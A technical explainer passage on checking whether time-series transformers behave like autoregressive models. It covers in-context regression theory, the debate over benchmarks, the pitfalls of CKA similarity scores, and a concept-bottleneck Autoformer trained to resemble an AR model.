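- If the score is close to 1 but the forecasts differ, the network is linear and has learned some other rule, such as repeating the latest value.
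- If the score is low but the mimic still matches the AR model, the network has picked up the linear dependence and added something nonlinear to it.

### What attention can do with autoregressive data

If an AR process generated the data, theory gives some idea of how close a transformer should come to the AR model. Zhou and colleagues proved several results for a simplified transformer in their study of in-context forecasting, which also supplied the formula for fading forecasts.

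Their network receives a history of *n* values, arranged in columns. Each column holds *p* consecutive values and the value that followed them. The last column holds the latest *p* values and a zero, which marks the place for the forecast. The network has a single layer of linear self-attention. This is attention without the step that turns scores into positive weights summing to one, and there is no feed-forward block after it. With this arrangement, the forecast is

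*x̂*ₙ₊₁ = *b*ᵀ*G A x*

where *x* contains the latest *p* values, and *b* and *A* contain numbers fixed in training. *G* is a table of averages computed from the history: how large the product of two values is, on average, when they are 0, 1, 2 or up to *p* steps apart. The forecast is still a weighted sum of the latest *p* values, as in an AR model, but the layer recomputes the weights for every history.

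For an AR(1) series, one version of this layer takes the average product of neighbouring values, multiplies it by a trained constant, and uses the result as the weight on the latest value. Suppose the true weight is 0.8. The layer would compute exactly 0.8 from an infinitely long history, but in a short one neighbouring values may happen to be more alike than usual, and the layer may compute 0.85 instead. If the latest value is 10, the forecast is then 8.5 rather than 8.

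Zhou and colleagues prove that such a layer can't have a lower expected error than the best linear predictor, and that for any finite history its error is strictly higher, however well it is trained. With normally distributed shocks, the gap shrinks no faster than 1/*n*, so doubling the history can at best roughly halve it. They also prove that as the history grows, everything the layer computes reduces to scaled copies of the last *p* values. In that limit, a suitable choice of *b* and *A* reproduces the AR forecast exactly.

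In an AR(*p*) process, the next value is a weighted sum of the last *p* values plus an unpredictable shock, so no forecaster can beat the true weights on average. Only the strict gap in the first theorem is specific to linear attention, and it comes from variation in the recomputed weights.

The analysis makes fairly narrow assumptions: one variable and a stable process whose weights never change. The rate of 1/*n* also holds for other linear stationary processes if the shocks are symmetric and not too extreme. Most importantly, the comparison is with the best fixed weights for that same process, whereas people use in-context forecasting when every new series has different weights. A single fixed set would then do badly, and recomputing the weights would be an advantage. A statistician would refit the AR model to each series, but those estimates would be noisy too.

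A full transformer could also avoid the gap, because the last column already contains the latest *p* values and one ordinary linear layer could apply the true weights to them. Zhou and colleagues leave the theory of feed-forward blocks and standard softmax attention for later work. In their experiments on simulated AR series, stacking up to five linear attention layers reduced the error to about that of least squares, but not below it. Softmax attention did slightly better than linear attention, but its error also stayed above that of least squares.

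Given these results, a transformer's forecasts should agree with an AR model's on AR data with a long history. Disagreement would suggest poor training or a history too short for the weights to settle.

### Matching a network to a textbook algorithm

A network that works out new weights for each history is in effect doing a small statistical estimation, so researchers can compare its output with that of known estimation methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of in-context learning as using the examples in the input like temporary training data while the network's own parameters stay frozen.

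The best-known comparison is in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), where Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and a weighted sum of them. The weights changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer them from the examples. The researchers compared the network's predictions with those of several textbook methods, including least squares, nearest neighbours, a single step of gradient descent, and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

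One measure of how closely the network matches a textbook method is the average squared difference between their predictions. A second measure fits a linear model to the network's predictions on a batch of new inputs and compares its weights with those of the textbook method, which means building a separate surrogate for every sequence. On both measures, a 16-layer network was very close to least squares and clearly further from the other methods. Its squared difference from least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

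The experiment's most convincing evidence comes from inputs on which the methods disagree. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit them perfectly. Least squares, in its usual form, gives the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the network's predictions matched the predictions from that set. Fitting the examples well would not by itself produce this match. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise, the network's predictions best matched ridge regression with the theoretically recommended penalty for that amount of noise.

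The best match also changed with the number of layers in the network. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Even the best match for the one-layer networks was not close, which is a reason to report the size of the remaining difference as well as the best match.

Even a nearly perfect match in predictions can't show whether the network carries out gradient descent or the least-squares formula. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs long enough arrives at the same minimum-norm weights as the formula. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) goes further by constructing a transformer that computes the least-squares estimate and giving a numerical example in which a trained transformer uses that construction.

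Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for time-ordered sequences in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* Each sequence is a first-order autoregressive process without noise, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *W s*ₜ, where *s*ₜ is a vector and *W* is a matrix that preserves the vector's length, such as a rotation. Because each sequence has its own *W*, the network has to estimate *W* from the sequence so far and then apply it to predict the next step.

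Sander and colleagues worked out the best solution for one layer of linear attention. If the input already pairs each step with the one before it, the best layer performs one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction errors of *W*, starting from zero. The proof assumes that all the matrices share the same axes and that the layer's parameters have a simple block structure.

Without the pairing, the best layer uses the trigonometric identity 2 cos θ *R*(θ) − *I* = *R*(2θ), where *R*(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ and *I* leaves everything in place. Applied to a sequence, this identity becomes the AR(2) rule for a pure sine wave, with weights 2 cos θ and −1. The layer computes the cosine from the sequence, whereas an ordinary AR(2) model uses a value fixed in advance.

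The correspondence with gradient descent did not extend far beyond this case. Sander and colleagues trained stacks of up to six linear attention layers and compared each with the same number of gradient steps. Stacks of up to three layers performed about as well as gradient descent, but with more layers, gradient descent was better by orders of magnitude. A full transformer with softmax and feed-forward blocks beat gradient descent. So the gradient-descent description fits a single simplified layer, but it is unclear how much of it applies to networks used in practice.

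When measurements are noisy, the candidates also have to include optimal filters. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained transformers on simulated systems with a hidden state and noisy measurements, each with randomly drawn parameters. Large networks with long histories came close to the Kalman filter, the optimal method for linear systems with Gaussian noise, even when the input left out the matrix that governs how the hidden state changes. Small networks, or large ones with short histories, behaved more like least squares or ridge regression, which don't track a hidden state. If the comparison had included only regression methods, one of them would have been the closest match for the large networks too.

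### Do the benchmarks need more than a linear rule?

All these tests depend on there being more than one good way to forecast the data. If a linear rule captures nearly everything predictable in a benchmark, any well-trained network will agree with a good AR model, and their agreement mostly reflects the data. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this is true of the standard benchmarks.

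Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, traces the argument to Ailing Zeng and colleagues. Their model DLinear, which splits the input window into a trend and a remainder and applies one linear layer, matched or beat transformers of Autoformer's generation. Transformer designers responded with better models, including PatchTST, which handles each series separately and uses short stretches of it, instead of single time steps, as its positions. Then FITS, which applies a single linear layer to the frequencies in the window, matched PatchTST with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters.

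Yıldırım's own contribution was a smaller PatchTST. On the electricity data at 96 hours, a one-layer version had an MSE of 0.130, the same as the published three-layer version. At 720 hours, its MSE was 0.205, against 0.202 for the published version. The small version was clearly worse on some other benchmarks, such as road traffic, where its MSE was 0.390 against 0.367 at the shortest horizon. Yıldırım attributes these larger gaps to not tuning the model separately for each dataset. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it and used one random seed per setting.

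A one-layer transformer is still nonlinear, so this result shows that the benchmarks need little depth, not that a linear rule is enough. The linear models' own scores are stronger evidence for that. On the electricity data at 96 hours, Toner and Darlow's linear model has an error of 0.133, only about 2% above PatchTST's, so at least on that benchmark, a nonlinear rule can improve the average score very little.

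Two models with similar average scores can still make different forecasts. By the formula for the difference between two forecasters, if two models had MSEs of 0.130 and 0.133 and an error correlation of 0.9, the mean squared difference between their forecasts would be about 0.026, or a fifth of either model's MSE. The debate has been almost entirely about scores, so it has not established how similar the forecasts are.

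Another problem with public benchmarks is that time-series foundation models may have trained on them. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) cite a count of 401 evaluation datasets, only about 6% of which had never appeared in the training data of any of 22 such models. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and used them to test TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google Research released in August 2026. They compared it mainly with ARIMA, a family of linear models that extends AR with terms for past shocks and for trends.

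When ARIMA was given the true number of lags and had to estimate only the weights, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 settings where an ARIMA process generated the data. The margin was sometimes small. On AR(1) series with 24 observations, ARIMA's scaled error was 1.351 and TimesFM-3's was 1.417. When ARIMA also had to estimate the number of lags, TimesFM-3 was at least as accurate on AR(1) series of every length.

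TimesFM-3's largest win over ARIMA on linear data came from series with a yearly cycle and only two years of monthly values. The automatic ARIMA procedure never chose a seasonal model for these series, and its error was 2.284, compared with 1.321 for TimesFM-3. With four or more years of data, the procedure found the cycle and was 21% to 24% more accurate than the network. A network can therefore beat a fitted linear model even on linear data, because the linear model was hard to fit. A researcher who saw only the two-year result might have concluded that the network had found a nonlinear pattern.

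Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3 on 101 real macroeconomic series, using values recorded after its documented training data ended. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of the classical methods.

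## Measuring similarity between the simple model and a part of the network

A researcher with access to a network's internals can look for where a pattern is represented, which comparing forecasts can't show, by comparing the AR model with a single component, such as one attention head. The two produce different kinds of output. The AR model gives one number per window, while a head may give 64, in no particular order or units. To compare them, Van Sprang and colleagues use linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing layers of neural networks. Statisticians had used the same formula since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient.

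### Computing CKA

The researcher first runs both models on the same inputs and collects the outputs in two tables, *X* for the component and *Y* for the surrogate. Each input has one row in both tables. The next step is to centre the tables by subtracting each column's mean. CKA is then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

For every pair of columns, one from each table, *Y*ᵀ*X* contains the sum of their row-by-row products. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the columns of the two tables vary together, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

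This example compares the AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3 to a network component that only stores the two latest values. Four windows are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Last two values | AR forecast | Forecast, centred | Component, centred (latest, previous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 9.0 | −0.9 | −1, −1 |
| 10, 12 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 1, −1 |
| 12, 10 | 9.6 | −0.3 | −1, 1 |
| 12, 12 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 1, 1 |

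The forecast's dot product with the latest value is 2.4 and with the previous value 1.2, so the numerator is 2.4² + 1.2² = 7.2. In the component, each column's dot product with itself is 4 and the dot product between the two columns is 0, so the component's term in the denominator is √(4² + 4²) = 5.66. The forecast's term is its dot product with itself, 1.8. CKA is therefore 7.2 / (5.66 × 1.8) = 0.71.

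If both tables have one column, CKA is the squared correlation between those columns. For wider tables, Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same number can be computed by comparing inputs instead of columns. CKA is high when pairs of windows with similar rows in the component's table also have similar rows in the surrogate's table.

### Which differences CKA ignores

Reordering or otherwise rotating a component's numbers does not change CKA. If the component in the example stored the sum and the difference of the two values, each divided by √2, the score would still be 0.71. Multiplying all the numbers by 10 has no effect either. Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to ignore these differences because they are accidents of training. For example, two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same features in a different order.

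Rescaling only some of the numbers changes the CKA score. If the component stored three times the previous value, CKA would fall from 0.71 to 0.29, and if it stored three times the latest value instead, CKA would rise to 0.82. The network's next layer could undo either change by dividing one weight by three, so the component is equally useful in all three cases.

Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity on two grounds. First, gradient descent learns first from the directions with the most variance, so the variance along a direction matters in training. Second, a measure that ignores every reversible linear map gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, so it can't distinguish between them.

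One test of these measures used ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, the test looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Canonical correlation analysis, a classical method whose score is unchanged by any reversible linear map, found it at most 10.6% of the time. In transformers the gap was much smaller and all the measures did reasonably well, so this test is a weaker argument for using CKA on a forecaster like Autoformer.

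### A surrogate with one number per input

An AR model that forecasts one value per window makes CKA easy to analyse. Any component's output can be split into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the output varies along them. Write λᵢ for the variance along direction *i*, and ρᵢ for the correlation between that direction and the surrogate. Kornblith and colleagues' general formula then reduces to

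CKA = Σ λᵢρᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²)

A linear probe, which predicts the surrogate from the component by least squares, has an R-squared of

*R*² = Σ ρᵢ²

The only difference between the probe and CKA is that the probe weights all directions equally, while CKA gives more weight to directions in which the component varies more.

Suppose a component stores the surrogate perfectly in one direction and something unrelated in an orthogonal one, and *r* is the ratio of the unrelated variance to the related variance. Setting the two variances to 1 and *r*, and the correlations to 1 and 0, gives

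CKA = 1 / √(1 + *r*²)

This is 0.71 when *r* is 1 and 0.32 when *r* is 3. The probe scores 1 in both cases, because the surrogate's value is fully recoverable. The four-window example has *r* = 1, because its two stored values contain the AR forecast (0.6 of the latest value plus 0.3 of the previous one) in one direction and an equally large unrelated quantity at right angles to it.

CKA can be high even when much of the component is unrelated to the surrogate, provided the unrelated part is spread over many directions. If it is spread evenly over *k* directions, the formula becomes 1 / √(1 + *r*²/*k*). With *r* = 3 and *k* = 100, CKA is 0.96, even though three quarters of the component's variance is unrelated to the surrogate.

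| What the component holds | CKA | Probe *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Only the surrogate | 1 | 1 |
| Equal unrelated variance, in one direction | 0.71 | 1 |
| Three times the unrelated variance, in one direction | 0.32 | 1 |
| Three times the unrelated variance, over 100 directions | 0.96 | 1 |

A third number, the share of the component's variance that the surrogate explains, fills this gap. It comes from predicting the component from the surrogate instead of the reverse. It equals 1/(1 + *r*), which is 0.25 in both of the last two rows.

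A probe score of 1 is weaker evidence for an AR surrogate than for most concepts. The AR forecast is by definition a linear function of the input window, so a probe on the raw window would score 1, and so would a probe on any component that just copies its input. CKA is a stricter test here because a high score requires the forecast to account for more of the variation in the component's activations than other quantities computed from the same inputs.

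Probes also overfit. A probe that reads 64 numbers unrelated to its target on 96 inputs will reach an R-squared of about 64/95 = 0.67 by chance on the inputs used to fit it. Probes therefore need separate test windows, which in a time series must not be near-copies of the training windows. In *The Platonic Brain*, a study of networks trained on brain recordings, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) split their data into contiguous blocks so that neighbouring windows stay on the same side of the split.

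### CKA cannot test an AR(1) weight

An AR(1) forecast is *c* + *wx*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the latest value. Centring removes *c*, normalising removes the size of *w*, and squaring the cross-products removes its sign, so the forecast and the latest value have a CKA of exactly 1 whether the weight is 0.8, 0.1 or −0.8. Any component therefore has the same CKA with an AR(1) surrogate as with the latest value. A perfect score can come from a network that has learned the right weight, a network that has learned a wrong one, or a component that just copies its input. The same is true at longer horizons.

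With more than one lag, CKA depends on the relative sizes of the weights but not on their overall scale, so weights of 0.6 and 0.3 give the same CKA as 0.2 and 0.1. Even the relative sizes have little effect when neighbouring values in the series are similar. For example, in a series that follows the AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3, the one-step forecast has a correlation of 0.984 with the latest value. A component that stores only the latest value would therefore have a CKA of 0.97 with the AR(2) surrogate.

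An AR score is hard to interpret without the scores of simpler concepts for comparison, at least the latest value and, for hourly data, the value 24 hours before the target. A stricter version removes the latest value from both tables by regression and computes CKA on the residuals. In the AR(2) example, the forecast's residual is 0.3 times the part of the previous value that the latest value doesn't predict. A component that only repeats the latest value has a residual of zero, so it can no longer match the forecast.

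CKA ignores overall scale, which is reasonable because scale has no fixed meaning inside a network. Later layers can multiply a component's output by any factor. The size of the weight becomes meaningful only in the forecast, where a sensitivity test can check it.

### High scores without the relevant information

To test what a high similarity score guarantees, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. During this process, they trained decoders to read task variables from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of moving dots. On one of the five sets of recordings, the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1, but the decoders still recovered this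 variable less well from it than from the real recordings.

CKA depends on squared variances, so it can stay high when a low-variance component is missing. Cloos and colleagues show that replacing one principal component of a dataset with noise of the same variance lowers CKA by roughly that component's share of the sum of squared variances. Suppose a surrogate forecasts many customers at once, 90% of the variance in its forecasts is a daily cycle they share, and the other 10% lies in a single direction that reflects recent departures from the cycle. A network component that reproduces the cycle but has only noise in place of the rest gets a CKA of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Yet the missing 10% may be what distinguishes an AR model from a table of average consumption by hour.

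This problem arises with 321 customers, or with a surrogate that outputs all 96 hours of the horizon, but not with a single-column surrogate, which has only one direction to capture. One option is to compute CKA separately for each customer and horizon. Another is angular Procrustes similarity, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and converts the remaining angle into a score. In the example with the missing 10%, that score is about 0.71. Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA on the data they examined, but not the reverse.

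They also found no general threshold for a good score. On one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

A few extreme inputs can dominate CKA in the same way. For example, a component might store the surrogate perfectly, with a variance of 1, across 1,000 windows. If it also produces a spike of 100 in an unrelated direction in one window where the surrogate is at its mean, *r* rises to about 10 and CKA falls to 0.10. A shared spike raises CKA instead. Two otherwise unrelated columns that both jump to 100 in the same window have a CKA of about 0.83. Electricity meters occasionally fail, so it's worth recomputing the score without the most extreme windows.

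### Low scores without a loss of function

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, produced the opposite failure. They used stitching, which feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another through a small trainable linear layer. They stitched a trained image classifier to itself, starting the linear layer as the identity so that it changed nothing. They then trained the layer to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it, while keeping the classifier's answers correct.

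CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, when Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together separately trained networks of two designs, the average CKA values at the join were 0.922 and 0.883. The altered activations were therefore less similar to the originals than activations from two different networks usually are to each other, yet the later layers could use them just as well. Presumably the linear layer stretched directions that the later layers barely use.

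These are classifiers, and the CKA score was deliberately lowered, whereas ordinary training does not optimize for a low score. Still, a CKA of 0.6 between a component and an AR surrogate can't by itself show that the network has distorted the AR forecast. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing CKA with stitching, and notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning.

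### Similarity by chance

The standard formula gives a positive score even to unrelated data, because every sample contains accidental correlations and squaring prevents them from cancelling. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use a known approximation for the expected score of two random tables with *N* rows and with *P*₁ and *P*₂ columns. It simplifies to

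chance CKA ≈ √(*P*₁ / (*P*₁ + *N* + 1)) × √(*P*₂ / (*P*₂ + *N* + 1))

For two random tables of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, this is 0.50. If one of them has 250,000 columns, it is 0.71.

When comparing a component with an AR model, the width of the surrogate matters most. With 96 inputs and a component of 64 numbers, the chance score is 0.06 for a single-column surrogate and 0.55 for one with 321 columns, one per customer. The second figure assumes independent customers, but real customers follow similar routines, which lowers it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the chance score grows with a representation's effective dimension, which is small when a few directions hold most of the variance.

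Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real data by comparing image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the scans so that the scans no longer matched the pictures, CKA hardly changed. A debiased version of CKA gave zero for the shuffled scans and a small positive score for correctly paired fMRI scans.

Every input is perfectly similar to itself in both representations, which inflates the score. The debiased formula therefore drops these self-comparisons from the table of similarities between inputs and adjusts the centring to match. The result can be slightly negative, which is normal for unrelated data.

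Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, although corrections can reduce the bias. They study the centered kernel distance, a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator. It uses the same cross-products as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides. This distance depends on scale, so a component that stores exactly twice the AR surrogate's forecast would count as different from it. The researcher would have to choose a common scale first, and that choice is arbitrary inside a network. Xiong and colleagues do not argue that their distance is generally better than CKA.

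### Shuffling, searching and the order of time

A more general remedy is to measure the chance level directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, keep one table fixed, shuffle the rows of the other, and compute the similarity again, 200 times in their experiments. They take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as a threshold τ and rescale the observed score *s*:

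calibrated score = max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

With an observed CKA of 0.39 and a threshold of 0.10, the calibrated score is 0.32. On random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for tables of any size, and for CKA they closely matched the debiased results.

Gröger and colleagues also correct for searching across many components. A researcher who compares an AR surrogate with every component and reports the best match will find a higher score in a larger network, even if all the matches are accidental. The correction repeats the whole search on each shuffled dataset, using the same shuffle for all components, and compares the best score from the real data with the best scores from the shuffled datasets.

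The corrections changed a prominent earlier finding that image and language networks become more alike as they improve. In Gröger and colleagues' data, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while a measure based on nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. *From Plato to Aristotle* disputes part of this. When the layers have different chance levels, the threshold for the maximum tends to follow the highest one, so the procedure can miss a real match in a narrow layer because a wide layer matches well by chance. The procedure could therefore have removed the CKA trend. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero in every layer, which makes it the safer starting point for a search.

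For time series, ordinary shuffling gives a significance threshold that is too low. Gröger and colleagues' guarantee requires every pairing of rows to be equally likely when there is no relationship, and they warn that grouped data need restricted shuffles. Consecutive hours don't meet this requirement because they are not interchangeable. Two smooth series can drift up and down together for a while by chance, but shuffling removes the smoothness, so shuffled series almost never do this.

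Waehner and colleagues therefore use circular shifts, which slide one series along the other by some number of steps and move whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. This keeps each series smooth and breaks only the alignment between them. In one comparison of networks for brain recordings with a network for images, nearest-neighbour similarity increased with the size of the brain-recording network. It increased at a comparable rate after shifting, so the trend was not evidence that larger brain-recording networks had more in common with the image network.

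*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) explains that a short circular shift leaves a smooth signal almost unchanged, so the supposedly unrelated series is still partly aligned. A short recording may not have room for enough shifts that avoid this.

Hourly electricity data add another complication, because a shift of 24 hours lines the daily cycles up again. The test can use this by shifting the data by whole weeks, which keeps the hour and weekday aligned and breaks only the link to each week's events. If CKA is no higher for the true alignment than for these shifts, the component and the AR model share only a calendar pattern. The test data cover about 31 weeks, which allows 30 such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03.

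A large number of rows can also make a similarity score look more reliable than it is. Van Sprang and colleagues calculated their scores on three batches of 32 windows. If each hour of each 96-hour window counts as a row, one batch has 3,072 rows. But if the windows start one hour apart, those rows come from only 127 different hours.

### Untrained networks and second measures

Shuffles and shifts test whether two representations are related at all, which is easy for an AR surrogate to pass because it receives the same past values as the network. An untrained network with the same architecture is a better baseline for measuring what training has added. Even before training, Autoformer takes moving averages and passes its input along residual connections, so some of its components may already resemble an AR forecast. Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers and found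 that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other.

Recent studies also tend to report CKA together with another kind of measure. Waehner and colleagues pair it with mutual nearest neighbours, which counts how many of a window's five most similar windows are the same in both representations. The two measures sometimes disagreed. Brain-recording networks that captured more standard features of the signal were more similar to language models by CKA, but not consistently by nearest neighbours. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports debiased CKA beside a correlation-based measure. The two correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, although CKA gave relatively higher scores to regions where a few directions dominate.

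For an AR surrogate, a held-out probe is probably the most informative second measure. As a baseline for their own design, Van Sprang and colleagues report CKA scores for an ordinary Autoformer that was not trained to resemble the AR model. Its nine encoder components score between 0.12 and 0.39 against the AR surrogate, and they conclude that the network is not highly similar to it. That is correct, but the scores don't show whether the network contains the AR forecast. For a surrogate with one number per row, a CKA of 0.39 could come from a component that consists of a single signal with a correlation of 0.62 to the AR forecast, or from one that contains the forecast exactly, alongside 2.4 times as much unrelated variance in one other direction. A probe would score 0.39 in the first case and 1 in the second.

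## Training a transformer layer to resemble the autoregressive model

No component of an ordinary Autoformer closely resembles an AR model, as measured by CKA, so van Sprang and colleagues changed the training objective to create that resemblance. The new objective trains one part of the network to resemble an AR model and another to resemble the hour of day, while the whole network still learns to forecast. This can show whether a transformer still forecasts well with an AR model stored in a known place, where people can inspect or change it. Because the new objective produces a different network, the results can't show what an ordinary Autoformer learns.

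The work exists in three versions. The 2024 preprint covers Autoformer on six benchmarks. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2025) adds synthetic data, an ordinary transformer and FEDformer, a relative of Autoformer that works with frequencies. The 2026 journal article repeats the preprint's error table but omits most of its similarity scores, including some that considerably change the interpretation of the results.

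### The bottleneck layer

Van Sprang and colleagues first fit an AR model to the network's training data, then freeze the AR model's weights. The network is an Autoformer with three encoder layers and one decoder layer. They use the second encoder layer as the bottleneck. They chose the encoder because it handles the seasonal part of the series. Using the middle layer leaves one layer before the bottleneck to compute the concepts and one after it to combine them.

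The bottleneck layer has three components. Training pushes the first towards the AR model's output and the second towards the hour of day. The third is free to represent any other information that helps the forecast.

The layer has two versions. In the attention version, the components are the layer's three attention heads, and the comparison with the concepts has to use the heads' outputs before a matrix mixes them. In the feed-forward version, the components are three slices of the feed-forward block's output. Van Sprang and colleagues write this output as a table and slice it along the first dimension, but they don't specify whether that dimension is time. Each slice presumably holds a third of the numbers for every time step, since each time step needs its own match with the concept.

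The researchers also remove the residual connection around the chosen block. Otherwise the first component could match the AR model perfectly while the information that the forecast depends on bypassed the block. The network loses a useful path, but the free component, which researchers can monitor, can make up for part of the loss.

The three-component bottleneck restricts only what the encoder contributes to the forecast. Autoformer's decoder also receives the second half of the input window, already split into trend and seasonal parts, and the future timestamps, so recent values and the hour of day can reach the forecast without passing through the encoder.

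### The training objective

The network minimises a weighted average of the forecast error and a similarity term:

*L* = (1 − α) × MSE + α × *L*_CKA

*L*_CKA = 1 − (average CKA between each concept and its component)

The free component does not enter the second formula. The setting α decides how much the similarity counts, and van Sprang and colleagues mostly use 0.3. Suppose the forecast MSE is 0.207, the first component has a CKA of 0.61 with the AR model, and the second has a CKA of 0.77 with the hour of day. The average CKA is 0.69, so the similarity term is 0.31, and the total is

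0.7 × 0.207 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.145 + 0.093 = 0.238.

At α = 0.3, raising the AR score by 0.1 would lower the total loss by 0.015, as much as lowering the MSE by 0.021. That gain in similarity would therefore offset an increase of about 10% in forecast error. At α = 0.7, the same gain would offset an increase of 0.117, more than half of the original error.

The objective has the same form as Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck for x-rays, but it uses a similarity measure, CKA, in place of the error on each concept. Each of their units has to equal its concept's value, whereas CKA lets the network store the AR forecast in any rotation or overall scale that works for the later layers. The component can also hold information besides the forecast.

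Van Sprang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tian and others that had already used CKA in a training objective, to keep a network similar to a pretrained teacher as it learned new material. For the bottleneck layer, Van Sprang and colleagues use the AR model in place of the teacher.

### A test with three sine waves

Van Sprang and colleagues first tested the method on their synthetic series, the sum of three sine waves with amplitudes of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and frequencies of one, two and three cycles per unit of time. The third wave also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They used the attention version with α = 0.8 and assigned one head to each wave, leaving no heads free.

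The CKA scores were 0.93 for the first wave, 0.97 for the second and only 0.37 for the third. The third score may be low because that head's target includes noise. The wave has a variance of 0.031 and the noise 0.04. If each time step counts as one row in the CKA calculation, a head that reproduced the wave perfectly and ignored the noise would score 0.031/0.071, or 0.44, which is not far above the actual score. A head could in principle reproduce the noise too, since the input window contains it, but Auto-Correlation averages shifted copies of the series, which tends to cancel noise out. Comparing the head's output with the clean wave would show how well it learned the wave.

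Only the bottleneck layer, where the objective applies, separates the waves. In each of the other two layers, the heads are near-duplicates of one another. All three heads in the first layer mostly resemble the largest wave, with a CKA of 0.78, and all three in the last layer resemble the second wave, with scores of 0.83 to 0.85.

The forecasts are less impressive, although Van Sprang and colleagues describe the network as forecasting well. Its MSE was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across five random starts. Always forecasting the mean would give an MSE of 0.70, the total variance of the series, while a perfect forecaster would reach 0.04, because only the noise is unpredictable. (If they standardised the series first, as is usual for the benchmarks, these two figures become 1 and 0.06.) An AR model with enough lags should come close to the perfect score, because a sum of three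 sine waves follows an exact linear rule based on its last six values.

Forecast error also fell as α rose, until the forecast term vanished. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that well-chosen concepts can improve a network. That seems reasonable here, but the concepts were the exact components of the series, which are never given for real data.

### Forecast errors on six benchmarks

The main experiments use six public datasets, which cover electricity use, road occupancy around San Francisco, 21 weather measurements, weekly cases of influenza-like illness in the US, eight exchange rates, and the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers (ETT). The table gives the MSE of each forecaster. Both bottleneck networks include a free component.

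| Data and horizon | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Same size, no bottleneck | Original Autoformer | AR model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 hours | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.497 |
| Traffic, 96 hours | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.420 |
| Weather, 16 hours | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.006 |
| Illness, 24 weeks | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 3.483 | 1.027 |
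| Exchange rates, 96 days | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| ETT, 24 hours | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

The 2026 article compares the bottleneck networks with the original Autoformer. The better of the two bottlenecks has a lower error than the original on traffic, exchange rates and ETT, and is within 5% of the original's error on the other datasets. But the original has only two encoder layers, so the network of the same size as the bottleneck networks is a fairer baseline. It differs from them mainly in having no bottleneck. Compared with that network, the feed-forward bottleneck raises the error by 1% on weather, 2% on exchange rates, 8% on illness and 12% on ETT. The attention bottleneck raises it more on most datasets, including by 28% on exchange rates.

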